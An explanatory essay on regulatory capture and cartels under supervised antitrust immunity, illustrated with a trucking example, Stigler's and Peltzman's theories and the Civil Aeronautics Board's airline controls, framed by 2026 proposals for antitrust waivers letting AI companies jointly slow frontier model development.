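# Regulatory capture and cartels in industries exempted from antitrust law and supervised by government

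## What it means to exempt an industry from antitrust law and supervise it instead

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids competing firms from agreeing on such things as price and output. Governments have sometimes exempted a whole industry from that ban and appointed a public agency to supervise the firms' agreements. American airlines, truckers, railroads and ocean shipping lines all operated under some version of this arrangement in the twentieth century. It raises the question of whether supervision ends up protecting customers or the firms themselves.

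Antitrust immunity is legal protection for an agreement among competitors that antitrust law could otherwise punish. It is called supervised immunity when the protection depends on a public agency reviewing or approving the agreement. Supporters argue that some cooperation among rivals benefits the public, and that an agency can check the terms where competition no longer does. Critics worry that the agency will come to protect the incumbents, the firms already in the market when the rule or agreement is made.

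The question became pressing for AI in September 2026, when Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering safety talks between rivals. Within a week, paying subscribers had sued Amodei's company, Anthropic, and three of its competitors, alleging that they had already made an illegal agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

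### What a cartel does

A cartel is a group of competitors who act jointly on price, output, quality or entry. Suppose three trucking firms serve one route, and each spends $40 to carry a load, including a normal return on its capital. At $100 a load, customers ship nothing, and each dollar cut from the price adds one load a week. If the firms compete, one that charges $50 loses its customers to one that charges $45, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is near $40. At $40, customers ship 60 loads a week.

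If the three agree on a price, their best choice is $70, at which they carry 30 loads and clear $30 on each, or $900 a week. (At $60 or $80 they would clear $800.) That $900 is a rent, meaning profit or pay above what competition would allow, and it comes from the customers who still ship. Another 30 loads go unshipped, although customers valued them at more than the $40 each would cost to carry. This wastes $450 a week in value that nobody receives.

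Private cartels are hard to keep together. Each trucker in the example carries ten loads and earns $300 a week. One that quietly cut its price to $65 could take the whole route, 35 loads, and earn $875 a week until the others noticed. A newcomer could do much the same at $60. So the cartel has to catch cheats and keep out entrants, and it can't ask a court to help with either because its agreement is illegal. A regulator that can make agreed rates binding and decide who may run trucks on the route can do both for the cartel. It could also use the same power to hold the price at $40. Which it does depends on what it knows and whom it favours.

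The example leaves out everyone except truckers and their customers, and a safety argument for cartels can start with harm to other people. Suppose each load does $30 of damage to people living along the road. The full cost of a load is then $70, and the cartel's 30 loads a week is the number a conscientious planner would choose. The match is a coincidence, because the truckers don't bear the damage and would charge $70 even if it were $5 or nothing. They also keep the $900, whereas a tax of $30 a load would cut traffic by the same amount and leave the money with the public. Anyone who defends a joint restriction on safety grounds therefore has to show why the amount of restriction firms prefer should be close to the amount the danger justifies.

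### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main American law against cartels is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. It outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". Violating it is a felony. *15 USC 1* sets the maximum penalty at a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual.

Antitrust law has many possible enforcers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the Department of Justice, which alone can prosecute crimes; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can bring civil cases; state attorneys general; and private plaintiffs, who file most antitrust suits and can ordinarily recover three times their losses. This matters for immunity, because a promise from one enforcer gives little protection if the others can still sue.

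Section 1 applies only to agreements. A firm that decides by itself to raise its price or hold back a product does not violate it, even if its rivals see the move and copy it. Because any contract restrains the people who sign it, courts do not read "every contract" literally. They sort agreements among competitors into two groups.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, without examining their effects. Fixing prices, dividing up customers or territories, and restricting output normally fall into this category. Such agreements are, in the courts' view, so rarely harmless that a trial over each one would waste time, so defendants cannot argue that theirs is an exception. Courts judge all other agreements under the *rule of reason*, looking at an agreement's purpose and effects and weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. They sometimes apply this rule even to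 restrictions on output, chiefly when the product could not exist without some agreement. Sports leagues are the standard example, because teams must agree on rules such as the size of the field and the number of players before they can sell matches.

The group an agreement falls into can decide the case. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that a court could readily treat a pact among AI companies to stop work when a model proves dangerous as a restriction on output. The pact may fail even under the rule of reason, because courts applying that rule would judge it by its effects on competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped to develop a bill on the subject, concedes that public safety is a poor defence under that rule. One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's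 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh competition against other goals. Firms that want to restrict output for safety reasons therefore have a reason to seek legal protection in advance.

### Routes to protection

The most secure way to exempt an industry is for Congress to pass a statute declaring that a specific kind of agreement does not violate the antitrust laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would do the same for AI companies that jointly delay a model to reduce certain security risks. Congress can also choose how much supervision to require. It may require an agency to approve each agreement before it takes effect, let the agency object only afterwards,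 or require only that the agency be notified.

Courts can also infer immunity that Congress has not explicitly granted if they conclude that regulation and antitrust law cannot sensibly govern the same conduct. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), for instance, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed brokerage commissions because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission authority over them.

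The third route, agency guidance, is the quickest and the weakest. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Such a statement describes how the two federal enforcers intend to use their discretion. It does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, as Just Security points out, and Congress passed the 2015 statute partly because doubts remained after the guidance. Agencies can also withdraw guidance. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they had published in 2000. In February 2026 they began asking the public what should replace them, according to the law firm alert *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. A company can request a business review letter, in which the Justice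 Department states its enforcement intentions about a particular plan, but the reply often takes months.

Some laws reduce antitrust liability without removing it. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, so a venture that harms competition on balance is still illegal. Partners who notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead doubts that the Act would cover a joint pause in AI development, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of the partners' products.

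### Capture and cartelization

Supervised immunity can go wrong in two ways that writers on regulation often merge. One is regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler made central to the study of regulation in 1971, and in which a regulator consistently favours the industry over the public. The other is cartelization, in which competitors come to act jointly. This can happen even when the supervisor is honest and hard-working.

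Suppose an agency supervises the trucking route and is told to approve only rates that cover cost. The three firms submit a joint rate of $60, with accounts that put the cost of a load at $60. The true cost is $40, but the agency can't easily find that out, because the agreement has removed the competition that would have shown what a rival was willing to charge. It approves $60 in good faith, 40 loads move, and the truckers collect $800 a week, most of the $900 they would have taken with no regulator. The accounts may also be accurate. Firms that no longer fear being undercut tend to let costs rise, through higher pay or slackness, and an agency that passes those costs on to customers approves the rent along with them.

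A captured agency with the same powers would knowingly approve a price of $70 for a load that cost $40 to carry, or turn away a newcomer who offered to carry loads for $35. Capture can also occur without a cartel. If the three incumbents undercut one another down to $40 while the agency kept the newcomer out, the public would still pay $5 a load too much.

Capture and lack of information require different remedies. Appointing new commissioners, or restricting the jobs they may take afterwards, might cure capture, but the agency would know no more about the cost of a load than it did before. Better audits would help an honest agency, but a captured one could ignore them. A high price under regulation is consistent with either problem, so to tell them apart one has to find out what the agency knew when it approved the price, and what it did when a firm asked to charge less or to enter the industry.

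### A government order and a permitted agreement

When everyone accepts that an industry should slow down, the government can order the firms to do it or permit them to agree on it among themselves. Felstead explains the legal difference using four designs for a pause in AI development, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in 2023. In the first, each company chooses to pause when its own model fails a safety test, under public pressure but without committing to anyone. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement. In the second, the companies sign a contract to pause together, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn it outright. In the third, each company signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to stop whenever the auditor reports that any company's model has failed. One firm's test result would then restrict another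 firm's output, which looks like a cartel, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies an arguable case for the rule of reason. In the fourth, a law requires the pause, so companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

The subscribers who sued in September 2026 made nearly the same distinction. Huamani reports that they object to a private agreement made without regulation or an exemption from Congress, but not to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption.

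When government orders a restriction, officials choose how strict it is and how long it lasts, and it also binds firms that would never have agreed to it. When government instead permits firms to make an agreement, the firms choose the terms within the limits of the permission, and they can usually stop when the agreement no longer suits them. Permission has some advantages. Just Security argues that AI security risks call for faster cooperation than official procedures allow, and the firms may understand the danger better than any agency does. But that gap in knowledge also makes the agreement hard to supervise.

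An order does not rule out rents either. If a safety agency capped traffic on the trucking route at 30 loads a week and gave the permits free to the three existing firms, the price would rise to $70 and they would collect their $900, lawfully and without ever meeting. Incumbents can therefore profit from a rule even if they had no part in writing it, and they can profit more if they did. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, made a similar point about the AI companies' requests, in remarks reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Speaking for himself, he said that firms seeking new regulations were asking for "barriers to entry", and that an antitrust exemption on top of them should make everyone "deeply suspicious". In the trucking example the two requests reinforce each other, because the exemption lets the three firms charge $70 and the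 entry barrier keeps out the newcomer who would have charged $60.

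## How regulated firms come to steer their regulator

The truckers in the example did best when the government both let them agree on a price and kept newcomers out. Economists took a long time to explain why a government would do this for three firms at the expense of everyone who ships goods, though others had noticed the pattern early. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railroads under the Act, satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. He added that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

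Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that this letter inspired the political scientist Marver Bernstein, who argued in 1955 that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. In his account, public anger at an industry produces a new agency, which starts out combative. The public then loses interest, while the industry keeps dealing with the agency every day. In old age, the agency mostly protects the firms it was created to control. Alan Altshuler credits the political scientists of the 1950s with describing capture and Stigler with explaining it about two decades later.

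### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians. His central claim was that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four ways an industry might want the state to use its power to coerce: paying the industry a subsidy, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes and promoting complements, and fixing prices. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. An industry may want fixed prices even after it has closed its market to newcomers. Limiting the number of trucking licences, for instance, does not stop licensed firms from buying more trucks and competing the price down.

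Stigler asked why the oil refiners had not demanded cash, which looks like the simplest of these favours. By his figures, federal quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the treasury. He answered that anyone who built a new refinery could have claimed a share of the cash. He thought the leading universities had made the mistake of seeking cash. They won federal research money but found no way to exclude other universities, so they could expect their shares to shrink.

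George Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. He pointed out that the airline regulator had not admitted a new trunk airline since 1938. The number of trucking and bus firms operating under federal licence fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although trucks were carrying far more freight. Federal deposit insurance, which a new bank effectively needed, had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent. Sam Peltzman had studied entry into banking as Stigler's doctoral student, when Stigler still believed that regulation had little effect. In a recollection quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman says that Stigler read his finding of a large effect and told him to come back in six months with "the right answer". Peltzman's finding stayed the same, and Stigler eventually changed his mind.

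Stigler gave three reasons why regulated firms would not get everything a private cartel would choose. First, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government first allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Second, official procedures add costs. Stigler cited an estimate that federal review, with its delays, made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. Third, outsiders can use politics to influence the industry's decisions, as when towns stop a railroad from closing an unprofitable line.

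### Why scattered customers lose

Voters outnumber the members of any industry, so Stigler still had to explain why voters put up with this. At the cartel price of $70, the three truckers together gain $900 a week and their customers lose $1,350, including the loss from loads that are no longer shipped. If that loss is spread evenly over 1,350 households, each loses a dollar a week. No household will spend an evening studying freight rates to save a dollar, especially since it would save the same dollar if a neighbour did the work. Each trucker has $300 a week at stake and might pay for a lobbyist even if the other two refused to contribute.

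The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each can enjoy the result without helping, and that large groups with small individual stakes fail most often. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese see Stigler's contribution as applying this kind of reasoning to regulation. Stigler admitted that the theory of group behaviour was unsatisfactory, and would say only that a more concentrated industry could probably put more resources into a campaign.

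Elections don't repair the imbalance, because a voter chooses one representative for hundreds of issues. Stigler imagined a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries. All ten will work to elect someone more obliging, but the people each favour would have hurt, mostly by small amounts, won't form a coalition to defend the refusals. Industries can also supply the money and workers that parties need. Stigler guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can legally hire a congressman's law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

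On this account, customers are best protected when they too are few and organized. Stigler found some support for this in occupational licensing. In 1960, people in licensed occupations were less likely to work for businesses than people in unlicensed ones, and businesses have the motive and the means to resist paying more for labour.

### The test on truck weights

Stigler's main statistical test concerned the weight limits that every American state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. He expected three groups to influence these limits. Farmers who owned trucks would want high limits, while railroads would want low ones, especially where their average haul was short, because trucks competed best over short distances. The public would tolerate heavier trucks where the roads could bear them. He tested these expectations with regression, which estimates how the limit varied with each factor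 while holding the others constant.

| Change in a state's characteristics | Four-wheel trucks (48 states) | Six-wheel trucks (46 states) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers | limit 3,360 lb higher | limit 4,370 lb higher |
| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | limit 2,870 lb higher | limit 7,880 lb higher |
| Share of high-quality roads 10 points larger | limit 2,641 lb higher | limit 2,528 lb higher |
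| Share of variation explained (R-squared) | 0.502 | 0.243 |

All the estimates have the sign Stigler predicted. He wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but that is true only for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks, the estimate for road quality has a t-value of 1.15, below the usual threshold of about 2, so it could easily be due to chance. Together, the three factors explain only about a quarter of the differences between states in the six-wheel limits.

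The weak road result does little to undermine Stigler's argument, since road quality stood for the public's interest and the railroad variable holds up in both equations. Carrigan and Coglianese raise a more serious problem, which they take from Carpenter. States with long rail hauls may also be sparsely populated. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature concerned only with safety might also have set high weight limits. Stigler's data can't separate the two explanations. His other regressions, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave even weaker results. More than half of the estimates were not significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

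### Why the regulator stops short of the monopoly price

In Stigler's version the industry more or less wins. Peltzman revised this in 1976 with a model in which the regulator wants political support from everyone it affects. The regulator chooses a price *p* to maximize its support, *M*(*p*, π), where π is the industry's profit. For any given profit, a higher price loses support among customers. For any given price, a higher profit wins support from the industry. Since profit depends on price, the regulator has to trade one against the other, and the best price satisfies

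−∂*M*/∂*p* = (∂*M*/∂π) × (dπ/d*p*).

The left side is the support customers withdraw when the price rises by a dollar. The right side is the support the industry adds, which is the extra profit from the higher price multiplied by the support each dollar of profit wins. The regulator gains by raising the price if the right side is larger, and by cutting it if the left side is larger.

On the trucking route, cutting the price from the cartel's $70 to $69 costs the three firms a total of $1 a week and saves their customers about $30, so a regulator who wants any support from customers will make the cut. Raising the price from the competitive level of $40 to $41 gives the truckers $59 and costs their customers $59.50, so a regulator who wins the same support from either group for each dollar it receives will leave the price at $40. But suppose a dollar for the truckers wins twice as much support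 as a dollar for customers, because the truckers notice it and show their gratitude. The regulator will then set the price at $60, where raising it by another dollar would bring the truckers roughly $20 and cost customers roughly $40. If a dollar for the truckers wins three times as much support, the regulator will set the price at $64.

So a regulated price well below the monopoly level is no proof that the regulator has resisted the industry.

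### Information, careers and a shared outlook

The honest agency that approved the truckers' $60 rate had no way to learn the true cost. In 1991 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled what can happen when an agency does learn it. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to investigate a firm that knows its own cost. If the agency reports that the cost is low, Congress cuts the firm's payment and the firm loses its rent, so the firm would pay anything up to that rent for the agency's silence. On the trucking route, a report that a load costs $40 and not $60 would end an income of $800 a week. Congress can guard against this by rewarding the agency for revealing low costs by more than the firm would pay to hide them, or by changing the terms of payment so that the firm gains less from hiding them. Carpenter and Moss complain that Laffont and Tirole's later book on regulation does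 not test the theory against evidence.

An agency may also rely on an industry's information without any bargain between them. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same volume, summarizes the political scientist Nolan McCarty's analysis of complex industries, where regulators need specialized knowledge that only the firms have. The firms can use this to their advantage even when the regulators are trying to serve the public. McCarty adds that the result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

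Firms can also influence regulators through the prospect of a later job. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior job at the cable company Comcast, just over a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of decisions that favoured the industry. Carpenter and Moss think capture is plausible in such a case, but the job alone doesn't establish it. The job could have been a reward that the commissioner anticipated when voting, or Comcast could have wanted someone who knew the field.

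Legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler influence he calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's worldview and sincerely believe that advancing its agenda serves the public. The way agencies gather evidence may encourage this. Noll and Owen observed in 1983 that participants in regulatory proceedings mostly have money at stake and present their demands as matters of fairness and efficiency. An agency that hears such arguments mainly from one side may come to believe them.

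### Industries that fought their regulation

Many industries have opposed the rules that Stigler's theory says they acquired. In Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a 2021 collection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the claim that industries generally acquire their regulation "a kind of fairy tale". Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, cites a 2014 rule that requires rearview cameras in new cars. Carmakers strenuously opposed the rule, which was likely to cost more than $600 million a year. He argues that regulators adopted it because they thought it would do more good than harm.

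Carpenter replies in the same collection that Stigler was writing about whole systems of price-and-entry regulation, such as the one that governed trucking, rather than rules like this one. But Carpenter finds evidence against the theory in the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962. Both made it harder to enter the industry, yet the established drug companies that stood to benefit most fought them. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler hardly distinguished Congress from the agencies. Legislators and agency officials answer to different people, so an industry might lose in Congress and then win at the agency.

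Peltzman has since conceded much of this. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, he accepts that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, citing the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. Once the regulation exists, however, the industry usually takes a prominent part in running it. This leaves a narrower theory, mostly about how agencies behave after they are created. It is close to Bernstein's life cycle, with Olson's logic to explain why the public loses interest while the industry stays attentive.

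### How deregulation became possible

Stigler's theory also did not easily explain deregulation. Within about a decade of his article, Congress and the agencies had removed many of the controls on airlines, trucking and railroads that the theory was supposed to explain. Peltzman saw an early attempt at deregulation fail. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee that wanted to let railroads and trucking firms compete more freely. Penn Central, the largest railroad by revenue, had just filed for bankruptcy. Trucking firms and their unionized drivers were by then the main beneficiaries of the ICC's rules, and they lobbied hard to keep them. The railroads and shippers, who stood to gain from competition, barely lobbied.

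Then Gerald Ford, who led the Republican minority in the House, called a meeting at the White House. He explained that most House members had some truckers and a branch of the Teamsters union in their districts, and that the lobbying had frightened them. He wanted the administration to drop the project, and it did.

By 1975 Ford was president, and he relaunched the effort. Paul MacAvoy, an economist on Ford's Council, told Peltzman that Ford had called him in on his first day and made transport deregulation the Council's highest priority, with a bill to be ready within 18 months. Within five years everything on the 1971 committee's agenda was law. This account relies on Peltzman's memory and, for 1975, on MacAvoy's. But there is some reason to trust the account, because it fits poorly with a theory that Peltzman helped to build.

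Peltzman attributes the reversal to the growing drawbacks of existing policy. Inflation had accelerated, so politicians could gain from pointing to a large industry where prices were falling. The government had also taken over Penn Central, whose losses of several billion dollars now appeared in the federal budget. In terms of his 1976 model, high freight rates had begun to lose politicians more support than the truckers could supply.

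Susan Dudley, who once held the same White House post as Sunstein, gives more credit to ideas. In her account, think tanks took up the work of Stigler and other economists, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airlines and then trucking, and President Carter promised in his first State of the Union address to cut regulation that raised prices. Coglianese notes in his own essay that public trust in the federal government also fell from 77 percent in 1964 to 36 percent within a decade. The left suspected regulators of serving corporations and the right suspected them of obstructing markets, so both could support repeal. These things probably helped, but the economists' case was not enough in 1971, when Peltzman's committee already had it.

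### What would prove capture

Stigler believed that who gains from a regulation shows what it is for. Carpenter considers this a logical error. A drug regulator that favours nobody but learns from experience will know more about companies whose drugs it has reviewed before, so it can reasonably approve their next ones with less hesitation. This gives incumbents a lasting advantage that they did nothing to obtain. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the record of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's did.

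Carpenter and Moss therefore require more than evidence that an industry benefited. By their definition, part of which Philip Wallach quotes in a review of the book, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others can dispute it. They must then show that policy moved away from that standard in the industry's favour, and that the industry sought the change and did something that could have brought it about.

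Some famous cases fail this test. Olney's letter shows what one railroad lawyer expected of the ICC, not what the commission later did. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, a decision later writers treated as a classic favor to existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no sign that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major group, including listeners and radio makers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception quality.

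Even proof of capture would not settle whether to abolish the regulation. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when the regulation does the public net harm and weak when it does some net good, and they suspect that strong capture is rare. Which kind it is depends on what would happen without the regulation. An agency that favours truckers by setting a price of $60 harms the public if competition would otherwise lower the price to $40, but does some good if the truckers would otherwise charge $70.

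By the same standard, the best evidence in Stigler's article may be a detail that comes before the regressions. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how much weight a road can bear, so it is hard to think of a public purpose for the difference, and the rule plainly helped the railroads. Stigler called the railroads' part in such rules "incontrovertible", but he inferred it from the wording, and a strict reader of Carpenter and Moss would still want direct evidence, such as the railroads' letters to the legislators.

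## Control of entry, fares and capacity: the Civil Aeronautics Board

Airlines offer better evidence than truck weight limits. For forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, what they could charge and which of their agreements were legal, and it explained its decisions in public orders.

Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board, a panel of five, in 1938. Michael Levine writes in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that the airlines lobbied for a couple of years to get their own regulator, and that a lawyer for their trade association drafted the law. Levine was well informed, having worked at the board as an attorney, but he was not neutral, since he wanted its controls abolished.

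*Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes the board's two main powers over each airline. An airline needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity that covered every city it served. The certificate required a minimum of service, which the airline could stop only with the board's consent. The board decided whether a route had any competition by choosing how many airlines to certify for it. The board also had to approve fares, and airlines on the same route generally charged the same.

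The board's third power was to exempt airlines' agreements from antitrust law. George Eads (1983) points out in *Airline competitive conduct in a less regulated environment* that the law gave airlines no blanket immunity. They had to file each agreement with the board, whose approval made it immune. The default favoured the airlines, because the statute required the board to approve any agreement it did not find "adverse to the public interest". In 1952 the board adopted a stricter test for agreements that plainly offended antitrust principles, requiring a clear showing of a serious transport need or important public benefits.

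### What happened to a newcomer's application

In 1966 World Airways, a charter airline, asked to fly passengers between Long Beach, near Los Angeles, and New York for $79. Levine recounts that World first needed a hearing, but the board had money to hear only some applications, so it ranked them. It gave World's a low priority because airlines already served the route, although none of them offered anything like that fare. Under another rule, the board dismissed as moot any application that had waited three years without a hearing, and it dismissed World's on that ground without considering its merits.

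Levine was at the board at about that time. He and an airline economist calculated that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with only two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats full. World later applied again, proposing a fare of $89 when the regular fare was $174.

A hearing did not guarantee quick progress either. In one case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, *Civil Aeronautics Board v. State Airlines, Inc* (1950), the board had combined 45 route applications from 25 airlines into a single proceeding. Route cases took months or years, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*, and airlines that already flew a profitable route could appeal to keep others off it. In the early 1970s the board stopped hearing most applications for new routes, an unannounced policy that became known as the route moratorium.

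In forty years of controlling entry, the board never admitted a new trunk airline, an airline allowed to fly the main long-distance routes. The Heritage Foundation counted 86 new airlines since 1938, all confined to lesser roles such as local or charter service. The number of domestic trunk airlines fell from 15 at the end of the Second World War to 11 in 1974, while traffic on the regulated airlines grew to nearly 230 times its 1939 level.

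The board's treatment of World looks more like favouritism than ignorance, since it spent three years avoiding the question of a lower fare and then closed the file. In its defence, Congress had told it to "foster sound economic conditions" in air transport, and to promote competition only as far as the industry's sound development required. The board took the first duty seriously and awarded longer routes to weak trunk airlines to keep them in business. But the airlines' lawyer drafted the 1938 statute that set these duties, so this defence mostly shifts the favouritism from the board to the law.

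### Two prices for the same flight

The board had no control over airlines that flew only within one state. California and Texas were big enough to have busy air routes within their borders, so economists could compare fares on those routes with fares the board regulated. Levine collected the fares below at the start of 1976.

| Route | Approximate distance | Board's fare | In-state fare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
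| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 340 miles | $44 | $22.50 |
| Dallas–San Antonio | 250 miles | $37 | $25, or $15 on nights and weekends |
| Boston–Washington | 400 miles | $51 | none |

On the California route, the two prices applied to the same flight. A traveller who bought the ticket outside the state, as part of a longer journey, paid the board's fare.

The economist William Jordan had compared California routes more systematically with routes in the Northeast. According to Reason (1973), he concluded that fares between states in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the board. Jordan used only a small number of routes, which were short and busy, so costs per passenger might have been unusually low. California also had some price regulation, though it was light in the early 1960s.

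The economist Theodore Keeler estimated what fares ought to be on 30 busy routes across the country. For each route, he calculated the fare that would cover all costs and a normal return on capital if airlines filled 60 percent of their seats and spaced them as closely as the California airline Pacific Southwest did. He then checked that his model could predict the fares California airlines actually charged. Published fares in 1969 were 20 to 95 percent above his estimates.

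GAO repeated the calculation at the Senate's request, replacing part of Keeler's cost model with the board's own and adding less busy routes. It found that from 1969 to 1974 the regulated trunk airlines charged on average 22 to 52 percent more than less regulated ones would have, depending on the year, and that passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion annually. Some of that saving would have come from tighter seating, so a passenger who liked the extra room would not count the whole difference as an overcharge. When GAO kept the trunk airlines' actual number of seats per plane, the low ends of the two ranges fell to 6 percent and $0.5 billion.

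The route from New York to San Juan, Puerto Rico, is a useful check because it is long and mostly over water. In 1956 the board gave a permanent licence for the route to Trans-Caribbean Airways, whose owner had good political connections. Levine says fares immediately fell by half.

The airlines' main answer was that profits on busy routes paid for flights to small towns. Levine thought their behaviour contradicted this. Since the mid-1960s the board had let unsubsidized trunk airlines drop almost any city they wanted to, and after a first round of withdrawals the airlines dropped hardly any more. United fought to keep stops in California's Central Valley that the board proposed to give to another airline. Most small towns already depended on commuter airlines, which flew planes of 30 seats or fewer, needed no certificate and got no subsidy. Levine did find exceptions. United still flew to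 Elko and Ely in Nevada, the home state of the senator who chaired the aviation subcommittee.

### Why high fares brought low profits

Scott Whitney reports in *Environmental Benefits of Reducing Excess Air Transport Capacity* that airlines' return on investment in domestic service fell from 11.4 percent in 1950 to 2.9 percent in 1960 and 0.3 percent in 1970. If airlines were charging a third more than they needed to, they should have been very profitable.

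The trucking route shows how this can happen. Suppose a regulator fixes the price at $70 a load and bars newcomers, but lets the three firms run as many trips as they like. A trip costs $40 whether the truck is full or empty, and shippers use whichever firm has the next departure. The route's 30 loads bring in $2,100 a week. Each firm adds trips to take loads from the other two, until together they run 52 trips at a cost of $2,080. Only $20 of the $900 rent is left, and 22 of the trips run empty.

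Airlines did much the same. The load factor, the share of seats filled by paying passengers, fell from 61 percent in 1950 to 49 percent in 1970. Levine points out that even these figures understate how empty the planes were, because airlines commonly put about 250 seats in a DC-10 designed for some 350. They also bought planes that would have made little sense at lower fares. The DC-7 cost 10 to 20 percent more to operate than the model it replaced, but it could cross the country without stopping.

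Employees probably received part of the rent too. An airline that could not lose passengers to a new low-wage competitor had less reason to resist union demands. New America's *Hard Landing*, a critique of deregulation, lists lower pay for flight attendants and mechanics among the policy's results.

Passengers got frequent flights and room to stretch out, but most of them would probably have preferred lower fares. Levine cites as evidence that people were joining bird-watching societies to qualify for cheap charter flights to Europe, even though these flights left from inconvenient airports and didn't land in the cities people wanted to visit.

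### The agreement to fly less

By 1970, fares were fixed and the industry was closed to new airlines, but nothing limited how much each airline flew. In 1971, three airlines asked the Board to let them set limits jointly. Their proposal is the closest parallel in the airline record to an agreement among AI companies to slow down.

The board had almost always refused even to let airlines discuss limiting capacity together. According to Whitney, who favoured limits on capacity, this changed when traffic dropped in a recession just as the airlines were taking delivery of wide-body jets such as the Boeing 747. American, TWA and United together lost $131 million in 1970 and another $94 million in the first three months of 1971. The board had urged each airline to cut back by itself but doubted that they would do so in time.

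In March 1971 the board let TWA and other airlines meet to look for routes where they might cut flights together. They picked 18 pairs of cities, and the board allowed negotiations on 13, overruling the Justice Department's objections to four of them. The board required its staff to be in the room, let rival airlines and consumer groups listen but not take part, and made the negotiating airlines pay for a full transcript and file it within ten days.

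American, TWA and United reached agreement on four routes, where load factors had been between 26 and 36 percent in early 1971. The airlines set targets of 50 percent for most of the year and 60 percent for the summer peak, then calculated the number of flights from these targets.

| Route | Weekly round trips before | To May 1972 | Summer 1972 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York–Los Angeles | 185 | 132 | 157 |
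| New York–San Francisco | 143 | 89 | 121 |
| Chicago–San Francisco | 147 | 105 | 126 |
| Washington/Baltimore–Los Angeles | 73 | 66 | 69 |

Outside the summer, this removed 156 of 548 weekly round trips, or 28 percent.

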